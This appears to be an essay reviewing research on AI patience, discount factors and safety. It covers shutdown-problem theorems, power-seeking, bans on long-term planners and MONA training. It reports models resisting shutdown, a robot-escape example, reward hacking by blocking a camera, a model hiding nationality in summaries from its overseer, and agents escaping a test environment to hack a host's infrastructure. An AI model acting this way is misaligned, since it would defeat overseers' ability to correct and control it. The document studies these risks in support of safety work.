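None of these tests comes close to measuring whether an advanced AI would give up resources now to have more in 20 years, and keep to that plan, which is what matters for people living under such an AI. A model that answers "wait" in a test gives up nothing and has no later chance to reverse its choice.

There is some evidence that models' stated preferences carry over to their other answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked the largest models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. But this compares answers only with other answers, so it doesn't show whether stated preferences predict actions.

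Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used questionnaires to measure how much three recent open models cared about other players, equality and the environment. They then had the models play games of up to five rounds, such as sharing a resource that could run out. The models' stated preferences did not consistently predict their behaviour. Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in the others. The questionnaires did not cover patience, but there is no obvious reason to expect stated patience to predict behaviour better.

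The method also distinguishes two reasons why a model might use up a resource too fast. The model may predict the later loss but give it little weight, which is impatience, or it may simply fail to look beyond the current round. A more capable model with the same preferences could look further ahead and behave much more patiently, so even good measurements of today's models could mislead us about their successors.

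A better test would let a model wait and record when it gave up. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) takes this approach, using the statistical methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. A better test would also offer something the model can use. For example, an agent with a hard problem to solve might choose between 10 hours of computing time today and 12 next week, and then have to work with what it chose.

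### The discount factor used in training

Knowing the discount factor γ used to train a system is not enough to determine how patient the system is. Designers choose γ and know its value exactly, but it is part of the procedure that changes the system, and the system need not end up valuing the future in the same way.

Suppose designers train a model to give financial advice with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and a grader scores each answer one step after the model gives it. Discounting multiplies the scores for "take the $100 now" and "wait for the $110" by the same 0.9, so it doesn't change which answer earns more reward, and the model learns whichever one the grader prefers. Even a model trained with a very low γ could always advise people to save for old age if its grader were cautious.

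γ does matter when the rewards themselves arrive at different times during training. Suppose a system can collect 10 points now or 12 points five steps later. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 11.4 points and training favours waiting. With γ = 0.9, it is worth only 7.1 points and training favours taking the 10. The second system has learned to act impatiently in this task, but we can't tell from that what it has learned to want. It may care less about later rewards in general, or it may have picked up a habit of grabbing points that has no effect on how it runs a farm.

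Designers can also change a model's preference without changing the discount factor γ. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model on example choices until it showed the attitude to risk they had picked in advance.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), two models bargain as buyer and seller, and the prompt gives each model both sides' discount factors. The paper points out that these are announced parameters, which the models neither work out nor reveal. A discount factor in a prompt can also differ from how much delay actually harms the person the model represents. For example, an owner in a hurry could tell an agent to bargain patiently.

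An agent that bargains well when its prompt specifies a discount factor of 0.9 has shown that it can follow an instruction about patience. It may follow an instruction to be impatient just as well, and neither result would show how patient it would be without such instructions.

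## Proposals to build AI that cares little about the distant future

If designers could choose how patient an AI is, they could use impatience as a safety measure. An AI that cared only about the next few days would have little reason to spend years gathering resources or planning an escape from human control. Some researchers want to train systems to be short-sighted, and others want to ban the most capable systems that plan far ahead. But impatience also makes plunder more attractive, as in Thompson's model, and it may make an AI much less useful.

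### Paying an AI to behave

In an online discussion of AI and ethics, one commenter wanted designers to hard-wire AIs with a high discount rate. The commenter expected the agents with the lowest discount rates to determine almost the entire future, and thought such agents would be extremely difficult to control through market incentives. An AI that spends its earnings quickly has to keep working for people, rather than saving until it no longer needs their money.

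Suppose people pay two AIs 100 units each and then stop. If η = 1 and savings earn no interest, an AI that discounts at 100% a year spends half of what it has each year and is down to about 3 units after five years. An AI that discounts at 0.1% still has 99.5. An offer of 10 units would then roughly quadruple the first AI's wealth but increase the second's by only about 10%.

A critic replied that the AI would soon have all the money anyway, leaving people with nothing to bargain with. The proposer answered that an impatient AI would spend its money on pleasures instead of investing it. That answer is reasonable if the AI has to earn its money, but a superintelligence could take what it wanted. The answer also doesn't address the critic's other point, that an AI more powerful than people will probably get its way whatever its discount rate, so its goals matter more.

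The critic preferred to program the AI to want what people want. The proposer thought people would also need a way to influence AIs after building them, because people's wishes would change, and eventually recommended two discount rates. The AI should discount human welfare at the same rate people do, since an AI that cared less about their future than they did could threaten them with a terrible future. It should discount its own rewards much more steeply, so that it wouldn't put up with people's displeasure now to get more rewards later. This seems better than a single steep rate, because the AI can care little about its own future and still care about everyone else's.

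### Why patient agents keep their options open

There is also a mathematical case for impatience. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies the best strategies for many possible goals. In its model, an agent with discount factor γ moves between states of the world, and its goal gives each state a reward.

Suppose a robot can let people switch it off, which leaves it in the "off" state forever. Or it can escape into a corridor, and one step later choose any of nine rooms and stay there forever. Each state, including "off", has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. If x is the reward for being off, c the reward for the corridor and m the reward for the best room, the robot escapes when

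(1 − γ)c + γm > x

The corridor's reward is 0.5 on average, and the best of the nine rooms averages 0.9. Since x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the robot escapes is 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.9γ, or 0.5 + 0.4γ.

| Discount factor γ | Chance that escaping is the better choice |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 1 | 90% |

A robot with γ = 0 compares only the corridor with being off, and is equally likely to prefer either. A perfectly patient robot disregards the corridor and prefers being off only if it ranks that above all nine rooms.

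Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average reward per step that an agent could get from that state on, averaged over possible goals. In the example, the off state has a power of 0.5 and the corridor has 0.9, whatever the discount factor. A more patient robot therefore has no more options here, though it cares more about having them.

The proof doesn't require rewards to be random. If a perfectly patient robot has a goal for which being off is best, swapping the reward for being off with a room's reward produces a goal for which escaping is best. For such a robot, being off is the best choice in only one in ten of the ways to assign ten different rewards to the nine rooms and the off state. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward (γ = 1) tend to avoid shutdown in many situations. They conjecture that for γ close to 1, the best strategies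 tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

This result supports making AIs impatient, but it covers only agents that act optimally in a finite world, and it counts all goals equally even though designers try to choose good ones. Impatience also doesn't reverse the tendency to keep options open. Turner and colleagues prove that in some sufficiently symmetrical environments, keeping options open is best for at least as many goals as closing them off, at any discount factor. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that greedy agents may tend to gather short-term power while patient ones gather long-term power, so an AI that cared only about today could still want control of a power station.

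*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the more basic objection that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve some goal, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. For example, a very patient AI that also cared about people's decisions might let people switch it off.

### What an agent would give up to stay on

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, links patience to shutdown more directly. He wants an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. The theorem applies to agents that meet these conditions:

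- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It is indifferent between two histories that give it the same utility at every step and in which people press the button at the same step.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Its preferences are complete. Between any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, so that a slight improvement to either would break the tie.
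- It is patient enough to accept some losses now for larger gains later.

Complete preferences make it hard for an agent to be neutral about shutdown. Suppose an AI wants to discover facts and can find between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long life. If the AI prefers more facts to fewer within each length of life, it can be indifferent in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, so it has a reason to want the shutdown button pressed or left alone.

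In Thornley's main example, the AI can discover 50 facts now and shut down at the next step, or it can spend this step blocking the shutdown button, discover 101 facts at the next step, and then shut down. Suppose the AI prefers 101 facts at the next step to 50 now, which requires only a discount rate below 102% per step, and is indifferent to an extra step in which it discovers nothing. Then it prefers discovering nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 facts now and nothing at the next step. It considers the 50 facts followed by an idle step exactly as good as the 50 facts followed by shutdown, so it gives up the 50 facts to block the button.

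More patient agents would give up more. If the AI could discover 100 facts at every later step and valued each equally apart from the delay, these are the most facts it would give up now to postpone shutdown:

| Discount factor per step | To gain one step | To gain ten steps | To avoid shutdown forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 586 | 900 |
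| 0.99 | 99 | 947 | 9,900 |

This is probably the clearest formal argument for impatience, but Thornley doesn't recommend it as a solution. An agent that never gave up anything now for a later gain would be of little use, and he argues that more patient agents can generally be more useful. He has instead explored dropping the requirement that an agent's preferences be complete. An agent could prefer 101 facts later to 50 facts now when both lives are equally long, but have no preference between lives of different lengths. It could then be very patient in its work without giving anything up to change when it shuts down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences to address the shutdown problem. If this approach works, developers won't need to make agents impatient to keep them from resisting shutdown.

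In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks arguments like Thornley's need many more assumptions before they support fears of catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when asked. An AI might likewise prefer to stay on but comply with a request to shut down. Thornley had considered training an AI to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. But Thornley argues that nobody could be sure the dislike covered every method, such as making threats or getting another AI to block the button, and that a patient AI might use a lot of resources to find one it didn't cover. That is a good reason to worry about patience even in an AI that seems obedient.

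Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing them to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply.

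The experiment didn't measure patience, so it can't confirm Thornley's theorem. But the models' task was over once they finished a list of maths problems. A model with a short task to finish already has a reason to avoid shutdown, and a discount rate that made it indifferent to the next decade wouldn't remove that reason.

### Banning long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes legally prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Governments would also tightly control the resources needed to build them. The article also calls for mandatory reporting.

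An AI that maximises its reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if they may withhold that reward. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy in a 2024 interview that such an AI could set its own reward to the maximum and then spend ever more energy reducing the risk of interruption, which would never reach zero. An AI that cared only about the next minute would gain much less from such defences.

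Cohen and colleagues don't think developers could safely find this out by testing. A capable AI given a real chance to escape during a test may succeed, and one that recognises the chance is fake can behave well until its developers release it. Cohen warned that tricking AIs into revealing themselves might work for years and then fail on the first one that recognised the trick.

The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a goal over a long time horizon. In the interview, Cohen said he would write this definition into law and judge capability by indirect signs, such as dangerous skills and the amount of computing used in training. The law would exempt systems that purely imitate people. He accepted that the ban would stop some harmless systems. He also said that some long-term planners would in theory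 be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build them reliably.

The proposal would spare regulators from measuring an AI's discount rate, which researchers can't yet do well, but they would still have to decide what counts as long-term. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the hardest tasks that an AI completes about half the time. This measures the AI's ability, not how much it cares about the future. An AI that could do a month of human work in an hour might care about nothing beyond that hour, while a much less able one might want to make paperclips forever. A limit on time horizons would stop the first system, which is harmless, and allow the second, though the second might be too weak to do much damage.

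Later proposals put less emphasis on patience. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which would be easier to observe than how much they care about the future. Yoshua Bengio, who wrote the *Science* article with Cohen, has since worked on a "Scientist AI", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents as a possible safer alternative to superintelligent agents. Its short-term version is a guardrail that estimates how much harm fulfilling a request could cause. It could block a dangerous request whether or not the AI carrying it out was patient.

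Cohen has also designed a short-sighted system called Boxed Myopic AI. It works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about its reward in the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The AI may understand how its advice will change the world, but those changes come too late to affect any reward it cares about. It therefore has no incentive to influence the outside world, although it could still manipulate the person in the room. Cohen admits that the seal would be inconvenient for uses that require high-frequency interaction with the economy.

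### Rewarding only the next step

Google DeepMind has tested a less restrictive approach. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It mainly targets hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to cheat later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action that maximises

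r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward and the others come later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains it to maximise only

immediate reward + overseer's approval

This removes all later rewards, as if γ were 0. The overseer bases approval on how useful an action seems for the future, without seeing its results. The system can therefore learn to take the first step of a long project if the overseer thinks that step is good.

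In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that its bad programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower during training but wrote programs that did better on independent tests.

In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used only the summaries to decide whether to accept them. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The conventionally trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English teacher had to spare. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using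 nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so the agent could score twice by blocking the camera's view. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the project's public data that an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, these rates were 0% and 99.9%.

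These experiments are good evidence that short-sighted training can stop an AI from learning a harmful plan, even when the overseer can't recognise the plan. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the grid environment was very simple. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks. A model might still attempt them for some other reason, and MONA doesn't stop single-step hacks, such as writing a program that looks up the answers to its tests.

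The method also depends on the overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned because the system learned to influence the copy. In the grid task, a system trained to look further ahead cheated more often, but it needed to look further ahead to do the task well when the approval was unreliable.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned what to approve. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that fails this often isn't much of an advance in safety, though the low success rate may be due more to the very short training runs than to the method.

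Even a very good human overseer would limit what the system could learn. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that making far more capable systems safe may require this loss, but they don't recommend MONA for present systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a naive version of short-sighted training might produce agents that can't plan for the long term at all, and suggests approval as a remedy.

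MONA shows that an AI can do work with long-term benefits without valuing the long term itself, because the overseer can supply the foresight. This weakens the objection that short-sighted AIs would be useless. But the method makes the AI only as far-sighted as its overseer, and it doesn't determine how the AI would value the future if it developed goals of its own.

### What people would lose

An AI that is impatient about everything would neglect many projects people need. Suppose a flood barrier costs 1 unit to build and prevents 20 units of damage ten years later. An AI that discounts at 5% a year values this benefit at about 12 units and builds the barrier. An AI that discounts at 50% values it at about 0.35 units and doesn't build it. People could pay the AI for each stage of the work, much as a MONA overseer rewards each useful step. The AI would then build the barrier for the payments,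 but would also have a reason to fake progress if that were easier and people wouldn't notice at once.

An agent with a short horizon may also seek risks that it would avoid if it looked further ahead, according to *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025). Suppose that in each round a machine can either earn 1 unit safely or take a gamble that is equally likely to yield 3 units or destroy it. If it cares only about the current round, it gambles, because the gamble yields 1.5 units on average. If it cares equally about ten rounds, it works safely for the first nine and gambles only in the last. A short-sighted AI running a power grid might similarly skip maintenance or overload equipment.

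Developers may not want to sell short-sighted AIs. Cohen's interviewer suggested that businesses would by default build systems without the constraints of Cohen's sealed room. Companies will generally pay more for an AI that can run a project alone for months than for one that needs approval at every step. An AI with a constant discount rate has no reason of its own to change that rate, but its owner might lower it to get more useful work. If only some developers built impatient AIs, patient AIs could still save more and end up with most of the wealth, so the commenter's proposal would need nearly everyone to follow it. Cohen suggests treaties and limits on other countries' access to computing hardware, which could be difficult to enforce.

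A short-sighted AI can still do lasting damage. If it discounted everyone's welfare at 100% a year, it would give a poisoning starting in ten years about a thousandth the weight of one starting today. It might then dump toxic waste in a river to finish a job sooner. An AI that steeply discounted only its own rewards would avoid this, if designers could keep that discount rate separate from the one it applied to people's welfare.

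Some harm requires very little planning. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Math for AI safety* adds that hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and that another AI agent, not a human, gave them this goal. The agents were taking part in a limited evaluation and didn't need to care about the distant future to do the damage, so making them care less about outcomes years away would probably not have prevented it. A more secure test environment might have.
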